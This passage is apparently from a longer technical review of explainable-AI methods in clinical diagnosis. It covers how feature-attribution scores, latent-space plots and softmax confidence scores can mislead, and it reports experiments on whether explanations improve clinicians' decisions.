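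*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* derives the scores that a range of measures give in a similar problem with two features. The suppressor gets a non-zero score from gradients, integrated gradients, marginal and conditional Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs near one case. The suppressor can also outrank the informative feature, so looking only at the top of the ranking does not help. The measures that give it a score of zero all use how the features vary together in the data. One of them is a less common kind of Shapley value, based on how much of the outcome each feature explains.

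Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested the measures on artificial 64-pixel images. Some pixels carried a class-dependent signal, some carried a distracting pattern, and a few carried both. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, and used the AUC to check how reliably each measure scored the informative pixels above the others.

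At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfect, but the AUCs of LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much worse the predictions become. Shapley values did moderately well, and the covariance correction of Haufe and colleagues had an AUC close to 1. Some measures, including permutation importance, scored pixels with only the distracting pattern higher than some pixels with only the signal.

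Both studies used linear problems, which favour the covariance correction, and both count a score as wrong if the feature has no association with the class. A researcher who wants to know what the classifier uses would not count the suppressor's score as wrong, because the classifier does use the suppressor. The results are a problem for anyone who reads the scores as information about the disease.

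Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a remedy that draws on causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for people with diabetes and 0 for others, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their model, 15% of people have diabetes. A reading of 137 then means an 81% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with $C=60$, but less than 1% after one with $C=100$, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. A careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects people from the disease.

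Martin and Haufe keep the Shapley formula but change what it averages. They score carbohydrate intake by how informative it would be if someone had set the glucose reading by hand. A reading set by hand gives no information about the patient, so knowing the carbohydrate intake can't help interpret it, and carbohydrates score zero. The method needs a diagram of what causes what and assumes that the diagram includes every common cause. Nobody can draw one for thousands of unidentified signals. Researchers might manage it for five known molecules, although smoking or diet could affect several of them and would have to be in the diagram too.

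### What a score cannot reveal about the network

Even someone who cares only about the network can misread an influence score. Suppose a network predicts risk from one marker. The predicted risk is 0.2 at the marker's reference level, climbs to 0.9 as the marker rises, then falls to 0.7 at the patient's level. By completeness, the marker's score is $0.7-0.2=0.5$. Slightly lowering the patient's marker would increase the predicted risk, though a doctor might expect the positive score to mean the opposite. If the predicted risk had fallen back to 0.2, the marker's score would be zero even though the prediction still responds to the marker.

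Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. It covers every measure that is complete and also *linear*, which means that in a sum of one-feature curves each feature's score depends only on its own curve. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, as implemented in the popular SHAP software, both qualify. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a patient, such as "rises with the marker" and "falls with the marker". For any decision rule,

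$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

which is no better than guessing. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the patient, some model has both. One only has to bend the model somewhere between the patient and the reference.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It requires a family of models flexible enough to include those bent curves, as neural networks are, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could be used to tell which direction raised the output and whether the output changed much at all. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on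 the tables, but no measure did well on the images.

The test of direction was harsh because it treated a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This fails even for a weighted sum, where a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score if the patient's value is below the reference average, yet raising the feature still raises the output. A user who checked whether the patient's value was above or below the reference would avoid this mistake and probably do better on nearly linear networks, though the theorem rules out a guarantee for all networks.

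Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect more than 90% of real responses without any false alarms. A computer can evaluate a small network that many times in seconds.

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values for a different reason. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some irreducible set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they prove that for any number of yes-or-no inputs, some functions have an irrelevant feature with a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a four-feature decision tree in which the irrelevant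 feature has the largest Shapley value.

A made-up risk score shows how this can happen. If marker 1 is high, the score is 1 whatever marker 2 is. If marker 1 is low, the score is 2 when marker 2 is high and −2 when it is low. The four combinations are equally common. For a patient with two high markers, marker 1 alone guarantees a score of 1, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of marker 2 is 0.5. Revealing marker 1 first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, while revealing it after marker 2 lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the two changes average to 0.

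The Shapley values are correct here because they average over situations in which some of the patient's values are unknown. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as two equally valid kinds of explanation. The objection still matters to a clinician who wants to know which results determined the diagnosis, since a Shapley value can point to the wrong one. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports cases in several datasets, but in one of them the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

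In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) apply six measures to a language model that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. They consider the variation between measures an obstacle to clinical trust, so they train a second network to produce a combined explanation that is stable and close to a weighted average of the six.

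The best version scored 1.6 for people with Alzheimer's disease and 1.0 for healthy people on an index of how much explanations change when the input changes slightly (lower is better). A gradient-based measure scored 5.6 for both groups. The explanations were much more stable, but stability was one of the training goals, and a stable explanation can still describe the model incorrectly. An average of answers to six different questions is also hard to interpret, because it may not be the answer to any of them.

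### What changes when only a few features remain

Selecting features first makes the scores easier to calculate. Shapley values require the network's output for every subset of features, and five features have only 32 subsets. With 66 training patients as the reference group, calculating one patient's exact marginal values takes 2,112 evaluations of the network (32 × 66). The 12 thyroid features have 4,096 subsets, which is still manageable. The 40 or so signals that one projection kept in the lung data have about a trillion, so software would have to estimate the values from a random sample of subsets, which adds error.

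With only five inputs, a report can also account for the whole prediction by printing every score, and a reader can check that the scores add up. In a network with 2,944 inputs, the top five features might explain 0.25 of a difference of 0.4, with the other 0.15 spread over thousands of tiny scores.

But selection also changes how credit is distributed among signals. If the projection keeps one of a molecule's five signals, that signal's score represents the whole molecule, which may rise in the ranking even though its role in the disease is the same. Dropped signals get a score of zero from every measure in the first table if the reference is a single set of values, though the conditional Shapley version can still give them credit. A zero therefore means that the network ignores the signal, but the signal may still be an excellent marker.

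Dropping duplicate features can make the ranking look more stable than it is. If only one of two interchangeable features remains, retraining the network on the same short list cannot swap them. Repeating the selection can keep the other one instead, so the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe now affects which features are selected rather than how they are ranked.

The other problems are as serious with five features as with five thousand. The XOR network's explanation depends on the choice of healthy reference even though the network has only two inputs. The suppressor example also has two inputs, and the misleading risk curve has one.

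### What a clinician can conclude from a high score

When the measure and reference are stated, a high score supports a narrow conclusion. For example, the ultrasound grade might account for most of the difference between the network's output for a thyroid nodule and its output for the average nodule in the training data. If the grade looks wrong, the doctor then knows which scan to review and can enter a corrected grade to see whether the prediction changes.

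The doctor should not infer from the score alone that the feature is associated with the disease, since it may be a suppressor. A positive score also does not guarantee that a higher value would make the network more confident. The most dangerous mistake would be to treat the feature as a target for treatment. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that treating a symptom may change the model's output without affecting the underlying condition. For example, a network that detects infections partly from body temperature may give a lower probability of infection after the patient takes paracetamol, even though the infection remains.

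The same is true of 2-hydroxyglutarate, the best marker in the clinical studies. If a technician could remove it from a tumour sample, the network would probably classify the tumour as unmutated, even though the mutation would still be in its DNA.

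## What the picture of the patients and the confidence score show

A supervised autoencoder ranks the inputs and also produces a plot with a dot for each patient and a confidence score, both derived from the same two numbers. Chardin and colleagues argue that the plot and the score let clinicians judge how reliable a prediction is and notice patients who stand out.

### Two coordinates and one score

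Chardin and colleagues' latent space has one dimension per class. With two classes, each patient gets two coordinates, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which give the position of the dot. Softmax turns them into a probability for class 1:

$$p_1=\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}.$$

The probability of class 2 is $1-p_1$, and the confidence score is the larger of the two probabilities. The score depends only on the difference between a patient's two coordinates. Patients at (3, 0.25) and (10, 7.25) are far apart in the plot, but both have a difference of 2.75 and therefore a score of 0.94.

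To demonstrate the system, Chardin and colleagues removed one random patient from each class, trained the network on everyone else, and then placed those two patients on the plot. They did this for each of their three datasets, and the network classified all six patients correctly.

| Data | Confidence score | Difference between coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Lung | 0.70 | 0.85 |
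| Breast | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Breast | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Brain | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Brain | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Patients with the same difference between $z_1$ and $z_2$ lie on a line parallel to the diagonal $z_1=z_2$, which is the boundary between the classes. Chardin and colleagues point out that the lung patient with a score of 0.94 is in the middle of their class, while the one with 0.70 is close to the edge of the other class. A patient's distance from the diagonal shows the same information as the score, so it is not separate evidence for the score, though a clinician might take it that way.

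Moving a dot parallel to the diagonal changes neither the class nor the score, so it does not affect the classification part of the loss. The rebuilding part shapes this direction. The network has only two numbers from which to rebuild thousands of signals, so it will tend to use this direction for something that varies a lot between samples, such as how dilute the urine is. The direction may still be useful, because a patient could stand out along it and have an ordinary score. But a long cloud of dots, or a gap within one class, may have nothing to do with the disease.

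### Clusters that training creates

In all three plots, the two classes form separate clusters. This is weak evidence that the network can recognise the disease, because most of the dots represent patients it was trained on, and training pushes the classes apart.

With enough features, a linear rule can separate the classes however the patients are labelled. It can do this for the 88 brain tumours even if their labels are shuffled, and also for the lung data, which have 1,005 people and 2,944 signals. The breast data have more tumours (271) than molecules (161), but a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear rule could still separate more than 99.9% of possible labellings.

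Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, demonstrated the effect with PLS-DA, which metabolomics researchers often use for such plots. They generated random points and labelled them at random. As they increased the number of features from half the number of samples to 200 times that number, the two groups moved further apart. Once there were at least twice as many features as samples, PLS-DA readily found a boundary that separated the groups perfectly. In cross-validation, however, the error rate stayed between 48% and 53%, no better than chance. The brain data, with 80 features per tumour, are well inside the range where this happens.

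Plots of real data can mislead in the same way. Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, used blood samples from 838 women who were healthy at the time, half of whom developed cancer within five years. They trained a variant of PLS-DA on only 240 of the women so that it would overfit. The model separated those 240 almost perfectly, but the two groups overlapped heavily in a plot of the other 598. The data had only 200 features, so a plot can mislead even when patients outnumber features.

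The lung results suggest the same problem. Chardin and colleagues describe the two classes in their plot as almost perfectly separable, yet the network misclassified about 19% of people in cross-validation. A plot of held-out people would therefore show about 190 of the 1,005 on the wrong side of the diagonal.

### Held-out dots and shuffled labels

Bevilacqua and Bro's remedy is to plot each patient with a model that was not trained on that patient. Cross-validation already produces such models, but their axes may be flipped or rotated relative to one another, so Bevilacqua and Bro rotate every model towards a common frame before combining the dots. They suggest that journals reject plots of training samples unless the model predicts new samples about as well as it fits the training samples. For a two-class autoencoder, researchers could more simply plot the held-out patients' confidence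 scores along a single line, with a colour for each class, without losing anything that affects the decision.

*From Samples to Insights into Metabolism* describes another check, the *permutation test*. Researchers shuffle the labels many times, fit a new model each time, and compare these models with the original. Metabolomics papers usually report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that the model explains in its training samples, and $Q^2$, the same share for samples left out in cross-validation. $Q^2$ is negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

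*Stratum-specific serum metabolic reprogramming in Saanen goats with graded Brucella serological reactivity* (2026), a study of goats exposed to the bacterium *Brucella*, illustrates why the second measure matters. When the researchers compared goats without antibodies with one of the antibody groups, $R^2$ was 0.98 and $Q^2$ was 0.54. From 1,000 shuffles of the labels, they estimated that labels unrelated to the true ones would still give an $R^2$ of 0.92, but a $Q^2$ of −0.62. A method that explains 92% of the variation in meaningless labels overfits severely, contrary to the researchers' conclusion, and would be expected to produce the clear separation in the plot. The test does support the more modest conclusion that the true labels can be predicted to some extent.

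*Salivary 1H NMR metabolic profiling of diabetic patients with and without periodontitis* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from the same kind of test. Based on 500 shuffles, it reports that its model, built from 26 people, cannot reliably classify new people. The study still used that model to choose 78 signals for biological interpretation, and that choice is doubtful if the model cannot distinguish the groups in new people.

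### What positions and distances mean

Neighbouring dots in the plot may not be similar patients, though a doctor may assume they are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested this assumption for t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that biologists use to draw cells in two dimensions. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the full gene data. On average, fewer than half were the same. They also calculated that preserving all the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

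To show how arbitrary the pictures can be, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant represented the distances within and between cell types about as well as the standard plots. With the brain data, even a linear formula could arrange the 88 tumours as an elephant, because it has enough adjustable numbers to put them anywhere on the page.

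Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter's measures were too limited. They agree that t-SNE and UMAP plots do not preserve distances, but they use better measures of whether neighbours and classes stay together and find that the plots do carry biological information.

The criticism of distances applies fully to a supervised autoencoder, which also reduces thousands of measurements to two numbers. Two neighbouring tumours have similar scores but may differ in most of their molecules, so a doctor should not expect them to respond alike to treatment. Another of Chari and Pachter's criticisms applies less here. They found that a cell's neighbours in the plot were a poorer guide to its type than its neighbours in higher dimensions, even when UMAP had been given the labels. But a supervised autoencoder makes its decision from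 the two plotted coordinates, so the plot contains everything the decision uses, even though it may misrepresent how similar the patients are.

Positions also cannot be carried over from one trained network to another. Adding the same amount to both of a patient's coordinates leaves the score unchanged, and the decoder can learn to undo the shift, so two equally good networks can produce very different maps. In *Toward Informative Representations of Blood-Based Infrared Spectra via Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Wegner, Zarandy and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with blood spectra from 523 people with lung cancer and 523 without. They trained ten autoencoders, one for each round of cross-validation, each reducing a spectrum to 272 numbers. They warn that the number in a given position may not represent the same information in different rounds, so they compared only overall results, such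 as the average AUC.

Their autoencoders learned without labels, so the coordinates are less constrained than those in Chardin and colleagues' network, where the labels tie each coordinate to a class. Even there, the labels determine only which side of the diagonal each class is on. So if a hospital retrains its network, a doctor cannot tell whether a patient's condition has changed by comparing the new dot with last year's.

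### Moving the dot

Gille and colleagues built a thyroid program in which a doctor can change a nodule's features and watch its dot move in the picture and its score change. In their example, the network assigns a nodule to class 1 with a score of 0.843, which corresponds to a difference of 1.68 between the dot's two coordinates.

This is more informative than a fixed plot because it tests the network directly. But the doctor should watch the score more closely than the dot, because the dot can move a long way parallel to the diagonal without changing the score. Gille and colleagues say that the tool gives insight into the network's reasoning. The tool shows how the output responds to the doctor's changes for one nodule at a time, and the response may be different for another nodule.

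They are also mistaken in writing that none of the classical methods shows how confident a prediction is. For two classes, softmax is the formula logistic regression uses to turn a weighted sum into a probability, so the network's last step is a logistic regression on the difference between the coordinates. A random forest can report the share of its trees that voted for each class. Even PLS-DA can be used this way. *Systems serology identifies FcR-related autoantibody signatures and functions for Sjögren's syndrome* (2026) plots the probabilities from its PLS-DA models against each person's actual status.

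The clearest counterexample comes from one of Gille's own co-authors. D'Andréa, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Application of machine learning methods to guide patient management*, fitted a logistic regression to 940 thyroid nodules, tested it on another 395, and published it as an online chart that gives each nodule's risk of cancer. Together, these 1,335 nodules seem to be almost the same as the 1,337 in the network study. (All 1,335 had uncertain or suspicious cell grades, so the network's 85% accuracy probably applies to such nodules too.)

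### When a score is a probability

Softmax always produces numbers that look like probabilities, but they may not match how often the network is right. A score is *calibrated* if, for every value $s$,

$$P(\text{prediction is correct}\mid\text{score}=s)=s.$$

Suppose a network gives 100 held-out patients a confidence score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.6. If it is calibrated, it will be right for about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. If it is right for only 75 of the first and 55 of the second, it is overconfident, and a doctor who relies on a score of 0.9 will be wrong for 25 patients in 100 instead of the expected 10.

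Accuracy and AUC cannot show this. If every difference between coordinates doubled, no patient would change class or rank, but a score of 0.70 would become 0.84 and a score of 0.94 would become 0.996. Training tends to enlarge these differences because, even after the network classifies all the training patients correctly, larger differences still reduce the loss. The scores therefore depend partly on when training stopped.

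Chardin and colleagues call their confidence score reliable, but their evidence is mainly the six held-out patients and the shape of the plots. Six patients are too few to show this. All six predictions were right, but if the scores were calibrated, the chance of that would be the product of the six scores, about 13%. The scores could be too low, or the correct predictions could be due to luck. To tell which, researchers would need to compare scores with outcomes in all the held-out patients, which cross-validation already makes possible.

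Calibration alone does not make a tool useful. About 35% of the nodules in D'Andréa and colleagues' study were malignant, so a program that gave every nodule a 35% risk would be calibrated but would not help anyone choose whom to operate on. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and how well the tool separates patients with the disease from those without it. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, so lower is better. For a predicted risk of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the patient has the disease and 0.64 if not.

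### Patients unlike the training data

Calibration can also fail when the patient population changes. In *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning for thyroid nodule malignancy risk stratification*, Fernández Alba, Carral San Laureano and colleagues (2026) trained five models on 432 thyroid patients who had surgery at a Spanish hospital before 2019, then tested them on 429 later patients. The two groups differed in several ways. For example, the share with tiny calcium deposits in the nodule fell from 19.0% to 10.5%.

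To check calibration, they fitted

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{actual}}}{1-p_{\text{actual}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{predicted}}}{1-p_{\text{predicted}}}.$$

Ideally, the slope $b$ is 1 and the intercept $a$, which they estimated with the slope held at 1, is 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as in an overconfident model. Logistic regression had a slope of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.43), so there was no sign of overconfidence, and its Brier score of 0.117 was the lowest of the five. The neural network had a Brier score of 0.131 and was also worse at ranking patients. Its slope was also 1.12, but only after a separate step had adjusted its scores to match observed frequencies in the training data, so this doesn't show that a network's raw softmax scores are calibrated.

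The logistic regression of Fernández Alba and colleagues underestimated the risk in later patients. They describe its calibration as good, but the intercept was 0.42 (0.15 to 0.67), so a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 14%. The error matters near the 9.55% cutoff they used for clinical decisions, because patients with predicted risks between about 6.5% and 9.55% had actual risks above it.

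A change in how common the disease is can have a much larger effect. Suppose a network is trained on the lung data, where nearly half the people have cancer, and is perfectly calibrated for that group. If a hospital then used it in a screening programme where only 1% of people have cancer, a score of 0.94 for cancer would mean a risk of about 15%, even if people with and without cancer gave the same kinds of samples as before.

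The network also tends to be overconfident about individual patients with unusual measurements. As a measurement moves further outside the normal range, the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off, and the difference between the coordinates then changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, the score approaches 1. For example, if the difference grows by 0.2 for each unit of a marker, a contaminated sample that reads 20 units too high adds 4 to the difference, which is enough to raise a score of 0.5 to 0.98.

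The plot will not always reveal such a sample. Chari and Pachter placed random points with no biological structure on a UMAP plot fitted to real cells, and the points took on the shape of the cell data. A sparse network can also miss abnormal samples because it discards most of the measurements. A sample from an entirely different type of brain tumour, with little 2-hydroxyglutarate, would probably land among the unmutated tumours with a high score, even if thousands of its other signals were abnormal. Chardin and colleagues hope that clinicians can easily see when a patient stands out, but the plot can show this only for abnormalities that affect its two coordinates.

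### Letting the classifier abstain

A classifier can decline to answer when its confidence is low. In their 2021 study, Chardin and colleagues used a linear method that measures a patient's distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the centres of the two classes and calculates

$$\rho=\frac{d_1-d_2}{d_1+d_2}.$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. A patient at distances 3 and 1 gets 0.5, and one at distances 3 and 2 gets 0.2. The method returns "I don't know" if the absolute value of $\rho$ is below a threshold.

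With a threshold of 0.45 on the brain data, the classifier rejected 10% of the tumours and made no errors on the rest. At 92.0% accuracy, it would have made about seven errors in all 88 tumours, so roughly seven of the nine rejected tumours must have been misclassified. This is a very good use of a confidence score, and it requires only that errors tend to have low scores, not that the scores are calibrated. However, Chardin and colleagues chose the threshold using the same tumours on which they report the result. Even if they had chosen it in advance, no errors in 79 tumours would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 4%.

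For the thyroid network, Gille and colleagues propose training two versions, one to avoid false alarms and one to avoid missed cancers, and trusting a prediction if both agree. This is close to an ordinary rejection rule, which withholds a prediction when the risk is too uncertain. Suppose one version is trained with missed cancers weighted three times as heavily as false alarms, and the other with the reverse. Ideally, the two disagree exactly when the risk of cancer is between 25% and 75%, so a single calibrated network with those two cutoffs could replace them. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both versions are trained on the same nodules and can make the same mistakes.

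*Conformal prediction* chooses the threshold in a way that comes with a guarantee. The researcher sets aside $n$ patients with known diagnoses, and for each of them calculates 1 minus the score that the trained network gave to the correct class. For an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the researcher sorts these numbers and takes the $k$th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

If this number is $q$, the system gives each new patient every class that scores at least $1-q$. With 22 tumours set aside and $\alpha$ at 10%, $k$ is 21. If the 21st smallest number is 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4, so a new patient with scores of 0.94 and 0.06 gets one class. A patient with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 gets both, which means the system hasn't chosen between them.

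On average, the answer will include the correct class for at least 90% of new patients. This holds for any network and any kind of score, calibrated or not, but only if the new patients come from the same population as those set aside. The guarantee would not hold at another hospital or in a screening programme.

The guarantee is also easy to misread because its error rate covers all patients, including those who get both classes. An answer that includes both classes is always right, so all the errors fall on patients who get a definite answer. If 40 out of 100 patients get both classes and the overall error rate is 10%, then 10 of the 60 definite answers are wrong, or 17%. The method is also limited in small studies, because an error rate of 1% requires setting aside at least 99 patients. With only 22, the method would have to give everyone both classes.

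### Training again on the cells that scored well

Truchi and colleagues used the softmax score to clean up their data. They switched off genes in lung-cancer cells and trained a network to distinguish the treated cells from untreated controls. Because the treatment doesn't work equally well in every cell, some cells labelled as treated may have hardly changed. After a first run, they kept only the treated cells with a score above 0.5, added an equal number of random control cells, and trained the network again. For HIF2, after 24 hours with little oxygen, accuracy was 87.3% without gene or cell selection, 92.7% with gene selection alone, and 97.7% with both.

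Accuracy is guaranteed to rise somewhat, because the procedure removes the treated cells that the network misclassified. Unlike a rejection rule, the procedure uses the labels, so nobody could apply it to a new cell whose treatment is unknown. Suppose a treatment has no effect, and the first network gives a high score to any cell with an above-average level of some irrelevant gene. Half the treated cells score high and are kept. In the second run, the same rule correctly classifies all the remaining treated cells and half the controls, so accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. Cross-validation of the second run cannot detect the problem, because the selection happened before it.

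More generally, if a share $q$ of the treated cells passes, this effect alone gives an accuracy of $1-q/2$. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the controls have the irrelevant pattern just as often and that the second run relies on it. For HIF2 after 24 hours, 84% of the cells passed, which would give an accuracy of 58%. The reported accuracy was far higher, at 97.7%, so the treatment clearly has a real effect. The same is true of LUCAT1, the gene behind one of the study's main new findings. After 24 hours, 90% of its cells passed, which would give 55%, and the reported accuracy was 86%. But for MALAT1, between 26% and 45% of the cells passed, depending on the conditions. This would give 77% to 87% without any real effect, and the reported accuracies were 78% to 83%.

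Besides measuring accuracy, Truchi and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds and checked whether the same genes kept a high rank. For MALAT1 and NEAT1, only the gene they had switched off did, and they drew no conclusion about other genes despite accuracies of up to 89%. The results for the positive controls, HIF1A and HIF2, matched what biologists already knew about when each gene is active. For two other genes, too few cells passed, so they skipped the second run.

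These safeguards are sensible, but different seeds give only limited protection. If an irrelevant pattern determined which cells passed, every later network trained on those cells could learn it again, and the genes in that pattern would look stable. A stricter check would be to run both steps on cells that had no real treatment. The experiment already included two control treatments that affect no gene, so Truchi and colleagues could label one "treated" and the other "control". Any accuracy above 50% in the second run would then show how much the selection adds by itself.

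## Whether explanations help clinicians decide

The fifth premise of the argument from few inputs is that clinicians make better decisions when they see the short list, the ranking, the picture and the score. The right measure for testing this experimentally depends on what the clinician wants the explanation for.

| Use of the explanation | What an experiment should measure |
|---|---|
| Catching a wrong prediction | Clinicians' accuracy when the system is wrong, and separately when it is right |
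| Deciding how far to rely on the system | How often they follow it when it is better than they are, and ignore it when it is worse |
| Talking to the patient | What the patient understands and can question |
| Choosing the next test | Which tests they order, and how soon they reach the right diagnosis |

Nearly all the experiments concern the first two uses. Many also record how much clinicians say they trust the system, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable.

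### When the system is wrong

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

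Without help, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Clinicians could see this evidence of the error, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

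The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. The fall was larger without the heat maps, so *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is wrong to cite the 9.1-point fall with them as evidence that transparency can be counterproductive.

A short list of inputs is very different from a heat map. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested something closer to such a list. They asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. The researchers wrote the supposed machine-learning recommendations themselves and made a third of them wrong. Some came with four items from the patient's history that were said to have contributed to the recommendation. Others came with prescribing rules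 written by experts, or with a placebo, a sentence saying only that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes.

A panel of specialists had scored each drug from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best). Without a recommendation, the clinicians' average score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
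| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when they received wrong advice with a list of four features, and this was the only kind of wrong advice that lowered their score significantly below 0.357. The confidence interval for this score overlaps with the one for wrong advice without an explanation, so the list may not have lowered the score further. But there is no sign that the list helped clinicians notice the error. Their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 with the misleading list, the same as when they decided alone.

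### How often the system has to be right

Suppose a system is right in a share $a$ of cases. If its advice raises clinicians' accuracy by $g$ when it is right and lowers it by $l$ when it is wrong, the average change is

$$a\,g-(1-a)\,l,$$

which is positive only if $a$ exceeds $l/(g+l)$. In the antidepressant experiment, the four-feature list had a gain of 0.040 and a loss of 0.095, so the system would have to be right about 70% of the time to help. Without an explanation, the figure is about 61%. These are rough estimates because the gains were not statistically significant, but they show why an experiment has to report the two kinds of case separately.

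The formula also shows how an explanation can raise average accuracy without helping anyone find errors. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. The system was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the system was right, its advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points without the explanation and 13.4 points with it. When the system was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without the explanation and 21.1 points with it.

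The written explanations made people follow the system more, whether or not it was right. Because it was usually right, their overall accuracy rose by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the prediction and its confidence. If the system had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same effect would have made them less accurate than people who saw only the prediction and its confidence.

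Doctors responded differently. In a harder task with 153 primary care physicians, Xu and colleagues found that those who saw written explanations benefited whether or not the system was right, but the explanations did not improve accuracy more than a plain prediction did. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports improvements of 17.7% with the explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations also brought the physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague.

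Both groups did worse on cases the system got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. A hospital could therefore reduce the harm from wrong predictions by asking doctors to record a diagnosis first, even if the system doesn't explain its predictions.

### Rankings of features in hospital data

Explanations that rank features from patient records are closer to what sparse classifiers provide. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. A suggested dose shifted the fluid prescription by 90 ml an hour on average, and adding a ranking of the features behind the suggestion did not increase the shift, which was then 85 ml an hour. Doctors who called the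 explanations useful were no more likely to follow the suggestions that came with them.

There is no agreed correct dose for sepsis, so this experiment measured influence rather than accuracy. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* by comparing clinicians' doses with an expert panel's. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 patients, first alone, then with a neural network's suggested dose, and finally with that dose and a list of the features and pairs of features that most influenced it, scored with a variant of Shapley values.

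| Help | Average error, units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Suggested dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation reduced the error by 0.12 units, which was not statistically significant. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the clinicians saw the same patients in every round, at least a week apart. For ten cases, He and colleagues also tried false explanations, made by shuffling the scores among the features. The benefit, a combined measure of accuracy and confidence, shrank or turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. They evidently read the explanations but could not tell they were false.

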